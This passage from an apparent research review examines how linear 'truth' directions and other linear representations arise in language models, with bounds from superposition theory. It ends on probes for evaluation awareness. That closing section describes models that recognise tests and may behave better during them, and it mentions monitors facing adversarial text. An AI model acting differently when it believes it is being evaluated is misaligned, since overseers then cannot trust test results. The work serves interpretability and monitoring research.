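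Inferring T helps the model predict y′. Suppose it has memorised every fact. If it also infers T, it can be certain of y′ in true sequences and spread its probability evenly over all attributes in false ones. If it ignores T, it must give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ every time. With many possible attributes, the difference in average loss approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

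Inferring T helps most at ρ = 0.5, where it lowers the loss by a full bit per sequence. At ρ = 0.99, the value used in most of the experiments, it lowers the loss by 0.081 bits. About 0.066 of those bits come from the 1% of sequences that are false, where the model avoids assigning high probability to the wrong answer. The rest comes from assigning slightly higher probability to the right answer in the true sequences.

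### How cancellation makes truth linear

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a transformer simple enough to analyse by hand. It has one layer, each token has its own coordinate, and attention averages the tokens so far with equal weight. Its only trained part is a matrix W, which transforms each token's vector before the averaging.

Averaging alone can't produce a truth direction. Truth depends on whether the subject and the attribute match. As with the number comparisons, a linear probe can't detect a match by adding a separate score for each. The model needs a nonlinear step, and the only one available is normalisation, which divides an activation by its length.

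Training gives W a structure that makes this step useful. For a subject, W subtracts the subject's own vector and adds the vector of its correct attribute. For an attribute, W does the reverse:

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x) and W e_y = α₂ e_s(y) − β₂ u_y.

Here e is a token's input vector, u is its output vector, s(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. For the true pair France–Paris, the sum is (α₂ − α₁)e_France + (β₁ − β₂)u_Paris, so most of the sum cancels. For the false pair France–Tokyo, the sum contains four different vectors and nothing cancels, so its squared length is greater than that of the true pair's sum by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

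Suppose all four coefficients equal 1. The activation at the attribute is the sum of the attribute's own vector, a vector for its position, and half of the sum above, since attention averages over two tokens. The first two vectors each have length 1, so the activation's squared length is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for a true pair and 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. The position vector is the same in every sequence, but after normalisation its length is 1/√2, or 0.71, in true sequences and 1/√3, or 0.58, in false ones. A linear probe can therefore detect truth from the coordinate along the position vector alone.

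The same effect helps the model predict the next token. When an activation is shorter, normalisation enlarges the next-token scores, so predictions become more confident after a true pair and flatter after a false one.

### Memorisation first, truth later

In the main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of the model, including the embeddings and attention. A typical model had one layer, a width of 256, and 512 subjects and attributes to learn. Throughout training, they fitted linear probes for T on equal numbers of true and false sequences.

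The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. At that point it gave the correct attribute with near certainty whether the first pair was true or false. Truth abruptly became linearly decodable only after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute on false sequences. As in the simpler model, the probe did no better than chance on activations from just before normalisation.

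The model had thus learned the facts thousands of batches before it encoded truth linearly. Such a clear gap is hard to establish in a released model. Truth may have had a nonlinear encoding in the meantime. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't fit nonlinear probes, and the results would have been hard to interpret if they had. The activation contains traces of both x and y, so a flexible probe could learn the 512 facts itself and make the comparison that the model hadn't yet learned to make.

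Memorisation probably came first because it reduces the loss much more than inferring T does. A model that guesses uniformly among 512 equally common attributes has a loss of 9 bits. When ρ is 0.99, memorising the facts cuts this to about 0.17 bits, and inferring T saves only another 0.08, so the first improvement is about 110 times as large as the second. In line with this, raising ρ delayed the truth encoding. The encoding still formed at 0.999 but not at 1.0, where the training data contained no false sequences.

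Small changes to the architecture also mattered. The simpler model, with fixed attention, did separate true from false even when trained only on true sequences. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the difference to trainable attention, which learns to ignore the first pair when it is never informative. In four of five runs with three layers, the model computed T at the first attribute and then copied it to the next subject. A one-layer model computes T directly at that subject. A probe at a fixed token could therefore give different results for a shallow and a deep model even if both encode truth linearly.

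The researchers also varied the width and the number of facts. By the end of training, truth was linearly decodable at the second subject for every combination except those with a width of 32. This could mean that encoding truth linearly requires a minimum width, but a model that narrow may fail to make the comparison at all. The result is therefore not evidence that truth is nonlinear in small models and becomes linear in larger ones.

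### From invented facts to sentences

The same order appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained transformers on sentences. They used CounterFact, a collection of simple statements about facts such as where someone works or which language they speak. They made false versions by replacing the attribute with another from the same relation, then joined statements in pairs that were either both true or both false. The models had a width of 256, two attention heads, and 2, 5 or 9 layers. Unlike the earlier models, they included feedforward blocks.

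Models of every depth memorised the facts quickly and in about the same time. They then developed a linear encoding of truth, and their predictions became less certain after false statements. By the end of training, a linear probe on the last layer distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly. The runs differed mainly in how quickly the probability of the memorised answer fell on false sequences.

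This replication shows that the two phases don't depend on single-token subjects or on an attention-only design. But the researchers again built the link between neighbouring statements into the data, and each model learned only one relation. They didn't test whether a direction found for workplaces would work for languages. These experiments don't explain how the truth directions in LLaMA-2 came to transfer between unrelated topics, which is what made those directions notable.

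Another limit is that the artificial falsehoods are random, whereas many real ones are consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on maths problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct completion 59% of the total probability it assigned to the correct answer and all possible errors. Matching the training frequencies would give 50%. Smaller models showed no preference for correct completions on the main dataset. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the correct share was 43.5–48.8%, and models of all sizes failed to filter the errors out.

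Krestnikov measured outputs rather than activations, but the result matters for the proposed mechanism. In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject. The same process might place a popular misconception on the true side, so it could equally well explain a direction that represents whether a claim is commonly stated.

Some evidence suggests that a large pretrained model tracks the truth of its context. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B statements about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false statements than after true ones. Adding a difference-in-means truth vector at layer 11 tended to raise the probability again. This is evidence that such a direction affects later predictions, but not that normalisation created it.

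### Pythia-6.9B through training

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two phases in a larger model by testing checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each input joined several CounterFact statements, and the statements before the last one (the context) were either all true or all false. The table shows selected checkpoints. "Facts completed" is how often the model's top choice was the correct last token. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model was after false context than after true context. The last column gives the results of a linear probe that predicted whether the context was true.

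| Training step | Facts completed | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | .001 | .383 |
| 1,000 | 1% | .005 | .467 |
| 3,000 | 24% | .219 | .587 |
| 5,000 | 44% | .217 | .648 |
| 10,000 | 55% | .286 | .667 |
| 20,000 | 66% | .355 | .754 |
| 40,000 | 73% | .329 | .759 |
| 80,000 | 82% | .419 | .799 |
| 110,000 | 85% | .485 | .835 |
| 130,000 | 86% | .565 | .783 |
| 143,000 | 88% | .518 | .831 |

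The change is far more gradual than in the small models. Truth starts to become decodable by step 3,000, when the model completes only a quarter of the facts and well before memorisation levels off. Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases, mainly because the entropy gap keeps widening after memorisation has slowed.

The probe results show little sign of a separate second phase, because the probe score and the number of facts the model completed rose almost together. By step 20,000, the model completed about 75% as many facts as it would at the end, and the probe score had made about 77% of its eventual rise above chance. The probe scores are also noisy, so small differences between late checkpoints mean little. The untrained model scored 0.383, well below chance, and the score fell by 0.05 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering.

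Each fact could still go through two phases even if the average over facts changes smoothly. New facts keep appearing throughout Pythia's training, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, whereas the small models are trained on all of their facts from the start. If Pythia first memorises a fact and only later uses it to judge context, averaging over facts learned at different times would blur the boundary between the two phases. The frequency thresholds in OLMo make this plausible, since common relations became linear long before rare ones. Tracking the probe's results separately for common and rare facts would test this.

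In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers found no evidence that normalisation, the cause proposed for the small model, makes truth linearly decodable. The signal instead builds up gradually over many layers. The small model therefore shows one way that predicting text can produce a truth direction, but the large model seems to use another. The predictive benefit of tracking truth generalises better than the mechanism does. The analysis covers only one size of Pythia, so it can't show whether larger models reach a linear encoding sooner.

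### Late, gradual or temporary

Other small models show that linear structure doesn't have to form late. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with about 50,000 parameters to compare neighbouring items in a hidden order. With 15 items, the model trained on 28 questions, counting each pair in both directions, and was tested on 182 questions about more distant pairs. Accuracy on the training questions reached its maximum almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, together with the share of variance in the item embeddings that lay along a single line. At the best checkpoint, positions along this line correlated with the true order at 0.96.

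Both then declined with further training. Singh explains why a line is favoured. Only an item's position along the readout direction affects the answers, so any other component lengthens the vector without improving them, and weight decay penalises length. This argument is about the best solution, not the path training takes, so it doesn't explain the decline. The decline shows that a study comparing only final checkpoints can miss linear structure that formed and faded.

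In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), by contrast, linear structure improved steadily in models trained on data with five independent hidden factors. The error of a linear regression that recovered these factors fell together with the model's loss, and 95% of the variance eventually fit in 10 dimensions, compared with the 242 needed to represent every combination of factors. The results likely differ because each factor is useful for prediction by itself, whereas checking whether a statement is true only helps a model that already knows the relevant fact.

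Kutluozen and colleagues showed with random networks that linear decodability needn't be learned, and *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) describes another such case. The truth encoding that Ravfogel and colleagues studied is more informative because the probe's accuracy started at chance.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived the whole course of training for a simple case. They measured whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts. For pictures of red and blue shapes, this is the cosine between "red square minus red circle" and "blue square minus blue circle". Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour, relative to the strength of shape itself. The cosine is then

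α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

For a linear network with L hidden layers, the final value of ν in the last hidden layer is a weighted geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the training targets:

ν_final = ν_in^(1/(L+1)) × ν_target^(L/(L+1)).

Suppose the inputs have ν = 1, so shape has no consistent direction, and the targets have ν = 0.04. One hidden layer gives a final cosine of 0.67, and four give 0.86. Greater depth makes the concept more linear here only because the targets are more consistent than the inputs. If the inputs were more consistent than the targets, greater depth would make the concept less linear.

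The cosine can also rise above its final value during training and then fall back, so longer training can make a concept less linear in this model. The peak is higher when the initial weights are smaller, and with very small initial weights the near-perfect stage lasts so long that it could look permanent. Earlier theory, including work by Jiang and colleagues, had predicted perfect alignment by the end of training.

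Yang and colleagues found the predicted effects of depth and initial weights in small image networks. The formula applies to linear networks without attention and covers depth rather than width. Using it also requires knowing how consistent the training targets are, which nobody has measured for next-token prediction. In their one test on a language model, Gemma 4 E2B, they examined a separate prediction, that nonlinear functions weaken alignment. Removing the nonlinearity from the feedforward block just before the measured activations improved alignment for all 18 translation concepts. This supports part of the theory but does not show how the directions formed.

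### A code that changes with width

The most direct test of model size used recurrent networks, an older kind of network. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks of six widths on the same task and found that the narrowest used a different code from the widest.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single vector, the hidden state. The networks here were gated recurrent units, in which gates control how much of each entry in that vector the next token can overwrite. They had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, each network received its previous output as input.

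Csordás and colleagues tested three ideas about how the final hidden state stores the sequence. The obvious linear code gives each position its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one sequence's hidden state into another's. If the network uses this code, it should repeat the second sequence with only the symbols at those positions replaced by the first sequence's.

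A second linear code assigns a subspace to each pair of neighbouring symbols. This suits a network that receives its last output as input, because it can look up the pair that begins with that symbol.

The third code is nonlinear. Each symbol has one direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines its magnitude. For example, if each symbol is 0.4 times as strong as the one before, the network stores the sequence A B C as

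h = A + 0.4B + 0.16C.

A is the strongest, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as input and subtracts it, which leaves B the strongest. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. To test for it, they changed a symbol at position j by adding the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled by a learned factor that depended on j.

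The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence, averaged over five runs. The second column shows how often the unmodified network repeated a sequence correctly.

| Hidden size | Network's own accuracy | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | .95 | .00 | .01 | .83 |
| 64 | .97 | .00 | .01 | .87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | .01 | .54 | .89 |
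| 256 | 1.00 | .18 | .97 | .91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | .91 | 1.00 | .95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .94 |

At widths 48 and 64, only the magnitude intervention works. Interventions on subspaces for pairs work about half the time at width 128 and nearly always at 256. From 512 upwards, each position has its own subspace. All the networks perform the task well, so differences in task performance don't explain why the wider ones appear more linear.

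The magnitude intervention also works on the widest networks, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes a related problem, in which sufficiently flexible nonlinear interventions succeeded almost perfectly throughout a network's training. The evidence that the narrow networks use a magnitude code comes from the failure of both linear interventions and from how the gates behave. At size 64, all the gates close gradually and together, as a fading magnitude would require. At size 1,024, different gates close sharply at different positions, which preserves each symbol in its own set of coordinates.

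### Feedback, probes and the limits of the comparison

The change depended on feedback as well as width. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their previous output, which makes peeling impossible. At size 64, these networks still solved the task, using a subspace for each pair of symbols, and the intervention for that code succeeded 95% of the time. At size 128, every position had its own subspace. So 64 dimensions were enough for a linear code, even though the task has 270 combinations of symbol and position, and the original networks of that size used a nonlinear code because feedback made it possible.

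The probe results show that the gap between linear and nonlinear probes can be misleading. The table gives each probe's accuracy at recovering the sequence from the hidden state. The peeling probe removes one symbol at a time, and the last column shows results for the networks without feedback.

| Hidden size | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Gap | Peeling probe | Linear probe, no feedback |
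|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | .01 | .02 | .01 | .92 | .31 |
| 64 | .01 | .04 | .03 | .97 | .89 |
| 128 | .31 | .55 | .24 | 1.00 | .98 |
| 256 | .89 | .98 | .09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 512 | .97 | 1.00 | .03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | .99 | 1.00 | .01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap between the two ordinary probes is as small at size 48, where the code is nonlinear, as at 1,024, where it is linear. At 48, both probes fail, although a probe designed to peel the code can recover the sequence. A researcher who relied on the gap would conclude that linearity fell sharply up to size 128 and then recovered. One who looked only at the low scores might conclude that the small networks had not stored the sequence. The same caution applies to the small LLaMA-2 model on which both linear and neural-network probes for truth failed.

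These results refute the claim that networks use only linear codes, and Lee and colleagues list them among the counterexamples. The results carry over less easily to language models, because a recurrent network must fit the whole sequence into one vector, while a transformer's attention can return to earlier tokens. The magnitude code also suits only information that a network will need in a fixed order, and most concepts in a text aren't needed that way. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could develop similar codes, but they didn't test any transformers.

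Being thousands of units wide also doesn't guarantee that a frontier model's representations are linear. The recurrent networks all had the same task, so the wider ones had more room for each thing they needed to store. A larger language model has more dimensions but also represents far more features, and Csordás and colleagues note that it may therefore face similar pressure to compress them.

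## Mathematical limits on storing features linearly

A wider model has more room for each feature only if the space its features need grows more slowly than its width. Mathematical results show that this space depends much less on how many features the model stores than on how many are active at once, and nobody knows how the number active at once changes with model size.

In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular. A model with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. Because of this overlap, a probe for one feature also picks up part of other active features. The total interference can stay small if few features are active in any one text.

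*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two features z₁ and z₂, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so the activation is h = z₁ − z₂. ReLU(h) recovers z₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers z₂, except when both features are active. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, these readouts have an R² of 0.99. The best linear probe has an R² of only 0.5, however rare the features are.

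The two features lie on a straight line, so this gap between linear and nonlinear probes comes from crowding rather than curvature. The gap also depends on the metric. In this example, the linear probe and the ReLU both have an AUROC of about 0.995 because the ReLU barely changes how the cases rank.

### Embedding features and decoding them

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Let z be a list of m feature values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are nonzero. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions,

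h = Az,

where column aᵢ of the matrix A is the direction of feature i. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a fixed linear probe bᵢ that recovers its value to within a tolerance ε:

|bᵢ · h − zᵢ| < ε.

The probe for feature i responds to feature j with strength bᵢ · aⱼ, so this product has to be small. The directions for "cat" and "happy", for example, can still be far from perpendicular as long as the "cat" probe is perpendicular to the "happy" direction. A high cosine between two concept directions therefore doesn't mean that a probe for one concept must respond to the other.

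If the decoder can be nonlinear, results from the 2000s on compressed sensing (recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that a width of

d = O(k log(m/k))

is enough, where O means "at most a constant times". The decoder considers every list of feature values that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest total magnitude. This recovers z exactly, but it requires a separate search for each activation.

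Linear decoding needs more room. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of d = O(k² log m) is enough, and that any linear decoder needs at least

d = Ω((k² / log k) log(m/k)),

where Ω means "at least a constant times" and the constants depend on ε. The required width is thus nearly quadratic in the number of active features, compared with roughly linear for nonlinear decoding. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with width if k stays fixed.

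The proof that this width is enough uses random directions, with each feature's direction also serving as its probe. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then k active features cause an error of at most kμ, so an overlap of ε/k is small enough. Random vectors with entries of ±1/√d meet this condition with probability at least 1 − δ when

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m − ln δ).

The lower bound holds for every choice of directions and probes. The m × m matrix of products bᵢ · aⱼ has rank at most d and entries near 1 on its diagonal. Noga Alon proved that such a matrix must have high rank if all its other entries are small. So if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. By a counting argument, some feature then has at least 2k others that interfere with it this much. At least k of them push its reading the same way, and activating those k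 together produces an error above ε. Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and a ReLU to the probe doesn't avoid this limit when the task is to detect whether a feature is present.

### A million features

Suppose a model stores a million features, each either 0 or 1. With a tolerance of ε = 0.5, a threshold at one half separates active features from inactive ones. With δ = 0.01, the formula for random directions gives a width of about 258k² for k active features. A model with 4,096 dimensions can therefore decode any 3 active features, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it can decode 4.

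The total number of features is much less of a constraint. At k = 3, the same formula allows about 225 billion features in 4,096 dimensions. Doubling the width to 8,192 raises this to about 5 × 10²³. But with a million features, doubling the width raises the guaranteed number of active features only from 3 to 5.

This guarantee is strict because it covers every possible combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead for decoding to succeed with high probability on a given combination. With random directions and no other noise, the sufficient width is

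d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

or about 153k in this example. The table compares the two guarantees, to three significant figures.

| Active features (k) | Width sufficient for every combination | Width sufficient for a given combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,320 | 459 |
| 5 | 6,450 | 765 |
| 10 | 25,800 | 1,530 |
| 26 | 174,000 | 3,980 |
| 53 | 724,000 | 8,100 |

By the weaker standard, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features and 8,192 for 53. These widths are sufficient but not necessary, so a real model might need fewer dimensions.

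A simple calculation shows when widening a model helps. Random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. If k features are active at strength 1, the interference in a probe's reading has a standard deviation of about σ = √(k/d). If we treat the interference as normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is Φ(1/(σ√2)). The table shows the effect of doubling a model's width while the number of active features stays the same, doubles or quadruples.

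| Width | Active features | Interference, σ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 400 | 0.31 | .988 |
| 8,192 | 400 | 0.22 | .999 |
| 8,192 | 800 | 0.31 | .988 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.44 | .945 |

Widening a model therefore reduces typical interference only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width. To guarantee a reduction for every combination of active features, that number must grow more slowly than roughly the square root of the width. In the last row, a linear probe does worse on the larger model even though every feature still has its own direction.

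The guarantee that matters depends on the use. Average probe accuracy depends on typical combinations of features, but a deception monitor may face text that someone has chosen to defeat it. Real features also aren't arranged at random. Vompa notes that related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, which helps decoding when they occur together. This similarity may make an unusual combination, such as Christmas in July, harder to decode.

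Some indirect evidence suggests that larger models store or activate more features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active autoencoder features was held constant. In Pythia, activations also fill many more linear dimensions as width increases. Neither result is a count of the features that the models themselves use, since an autoencoder may split one feature into several or merge several into one.

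### Interference in real models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how interference affects a model's loss. They trained small networks to compress a long list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They adjusted weight decay to control how many features each network kept.

With weak superposition, the networks stored only the most common features, and the loss came mainly from the ones they dropped. With strong superposition, they stored nearly all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. In this case, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of feature frequencies. It also rose in proportion to the average number of active features, so doubling both that number and the width would leave the loss about the same.

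The researchers then examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and the token's row of the unembedding matrix as that feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. If Pythia followed this rule exactly, a typical overlap would fall from 0.044 at a width of 512 to 0.016 at 4,096.

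This is evidence that wider models have less interference between tokens, but the same may not be true of concepts, because the number of concepts a model represents might grow with the model even if its vocabulary doesn't. The study also doesn't measure how many concepts are active at once. Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d too, so the result doesn't show that training arranged the tokens in any special way.

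Liu and colleagues also fitted the part of the models' loss that depends on size to a power of width. This part of the loss fell as d^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the d^(−1) of the small networks. However, wider models are usually deeper too, and depth can lower the loss by itself, so Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted separate terms for training time, width and depth. They describe the Pythia evidence for the width and depth terms as less conclusive than that for training time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes. Their fit to DeepMind's Chinchilla models supports all three terms better.

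Liu and colleagues observe that models seem to have grown from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding layers rather than width. Extra layers do not increase the number of dimensions each layer has for storing features.

### Longer training and more varied data

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, prove that training can push concepts towards a linear form. In their model of language, each token corresponds to a combination of binary concepts, so "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. For each pair of tokens that differ in one concept, take the difference Δ between their unembedding vectors. On a simplified part of the prediction problem, gradient descent makes these differences parallel:

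cos(Δ, Δ′) → 1 as the number of training steps → ∞,

where Δ and Δ′ come from any two pairs that differ in the same concept. This happens because every pair poses the same classification problem, and gradient descent approaches the same best-separating direction for each.

The theorem predicts that longer training makes concepts more linear, but not how quickly this happens or how model size affects it. It also covers only part of the training problem. In the linear networks that Yang and colleagues analysed, alignment could rise and then fall with further training.

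The prediction about data concerns its variety rather than its quantity. If a model learns from too few kinds of context, the direction for one concept can depend on the value of another. A wider range of contexts can separate the two concepts. Jiang and colleagues found average cosines of at least 0.97 in simulations with three to seven concepts, but alignment was weaker in LLaMA-2.

Longer training can also reduce errors without changing the feature directions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained small networks with fixed random feature directions. The loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time for much of training, until the networks' width limited further improvement.

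### Possible codes and learned codes

The bounds of Garg and colleagues describe what some choice of directions and probes can achieve, not which code training finds. Shi and colleagues describe small trained networks that arrange features in opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons, depending on the training objective and on how often features occur together. A network may also use a nonlinear code even when a linear one would fit, as the narrow recurrent networks with feedback did.

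It is also unclear whether language models pack features too densely for linear decoding. Vompa tested this indirectly on Qwen3-4B by replacing its activations with reconstructions from several kinds of sparse autoencoder. A standard autoencoder, which finds all active features in one step, raised the model's loss by 0.100. One that found features one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next, raised it by 0.041. Interference might therefore hide some features from a one-step decoder. But another method that made repeated corrections raised the loss by up to 0.132, so nonlinear decoding didn't consistently help. Vompa says it remains unknown how far language models rely on linear accessibility.

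Storing features also takes less width than computing them. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute whether both features in a pair are active, for n chosen pairs. With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, a design that can handle any list of n pairs needs a width of at least a constant times √(n log n). Storing the n results needs a width proportional only to log n, if the number active at once is fixed. Quadrupling n therefore at least doubles the width needed for computing but adds only a constant to the width needed for storage. A larger model's extra width may matter more for computing new features than for keeping existing ones apart. However, a trained network has to perform only one particular set of computations, so it may need less width than this bound suggests.

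## Extending the trends to frontier models

Most of the models in these studies have 70 billion parameters or fewer, and developers rarely publish the sizes of the most capable closed models. Any claim about linearity in frontier models therefore extrapolates from the data. Evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between tests and real use, shows how hard this is. One study proposed a scaling law for it, and two later studies applied almost the same probes to other models.

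Evaluation awareness matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was taking a test.

### A proposed power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They started from 203 artificial examples, such as a question asking whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with "Yes" and "No" as possible answers. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for testing and for deployment. They then used this direction to score 400 prompts from another dataset, of which 200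 resemble tests and 200 resemble ordinary requests. Each prompt's score was the average over all its tokens.

Their measure of awareness is the distance between AUROC and 0.5 at the best layer, so an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as one of 0.8. This makes sense for testing whether a direction separates the two kinds of prompt. But an AUROC of 0.2 also means the direction points the wrong way on the new prompts, which would make it misleading as a monitor.

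A power law has the form y = aN^b, where N is the number of parameters. Forecasting the next model requires values for a and b, which Chaudhary and colleagues don't give. They show a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line but no measure of fit or uncertainty interval. The paper reports 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family, five of them Gemma 3 models. Only one of the ten has more than 27 billion parameters.

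The researchers left Qwen 2.5, whose scores did not rise with model size, out of the main analysis. They cited its unusual results and evidence that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks. Leaving out a family partly because it doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look more general than it is. Gemma 3 27B was also an outlier, but they kept it. Scores also depend on formatting, since GPT-OSS-20B's score fell substantially when they replaced its default chat template.

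### Trends within families

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same examples and 400 prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the prompts. The models could not complete the prompts from the first 60% of the text, and the prompts were less predictable to the models than similar questions were. These results don't rule out broader exposure to writing about AI tests, but they weaken the case for excluding Qwen.

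In the table, depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The last column shows how often the model was right when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | .711 | .330 | .560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | .791 | .960 | .492 |
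| Qwen 2.5 3B | .792 | .970 | .475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .690 | .560 | .590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | .754 | .021 | .615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | .730 | .031 | .588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | .756 | .885 | .770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .660 | .976 | .610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .586 | .304 | .507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .873 | .375 | .508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .694 | .430 | .515 |

AUROC rises and falls in Qwen 2.5 and falls steadily in Gemma 2, so a single rising power law doesn't describe these models. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. The drop between Qwen's 3B and 7B models is too large to be sampling error alone, but the difference between 14B and 32B could be.

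They don't establish a general decline either. Across all 11, the correlation between AUROC and log size is about −0.55, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.87 to 0.07.

A larger set of models shows almost no relationship between size and probe AUROC. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of probe on 36 model variants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The correlation between the published AUROCs and the logarithm of model size is about −0.05. AUROC did rise with size in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, from .680 at 1B to .755 at 4B and .810 at 12B. Half of the named models behind the power law were Gemma 3 models, so the original trend could be real for that family without applying to language models in general. AUROC did not rise steadily in the base versions of the same models, which scored .761, .773 and .696.

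Manek's results for Llama 3.2 replicate closely, with AUROCs of .860 and .696 for the tuned 1B and 3B models, but the decline in Gemma 2 does not replicate. Nayan and colleagues found a higher score at 9B than at 2B in both the base and tuned versions. Their best layer for the 9B model was layer 4, near the start of the network, while Manek's was near the end. If different runs of almost the same method can give such different results for one model, three data points within a family are weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

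### What the best layer detects

Manek emphasises that the best layer moves from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers.

The Qwen 2.5 14B results suggest a simpler explanation. The model has 48 layers, so a depth of .021 is the first layer, and Manek read the activations before each layer's computation. Each activation there is the token's embedding, which is the same in any context. Averaging the probe's scores over a prompt is therefore the same as averaging a fixed score for each token. The probe can detect that test prompts use different words, but the model hasn't yet processed the prompt. In the 32B model, the best activations come after only one layer.

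The shift may therefore mean that the artificial examples gave a worse direction in the later layers of the large models, leaving word choice as the best signal. Training a separate probe on ordinary test prompts at each layer would distinguish this from a real change in where the model represents evaluation.

Nayan and colleagues trained such a probe on Gemma 2 9B. It scored .996 on held-out prompts, compared with .707 for the direction from artificial examples. A linear probe could separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly in a model of modest size. The supposed scaling law therefore describes transfer from one dataset to another and is weak evidence of how linearly models represent the difference.

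Even a score of .996 might reflect the prompts' format rather than their purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, then rewrote some of the requests in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. When the training data included both kinds of prompt in both formats, that rate fell to 7.2%.

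That improvement shows that a linear probe can ignore format when its training data requires it, but the probe may not have found a general concept of evaluation. The conversational "evaluation" prompts were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset instead.

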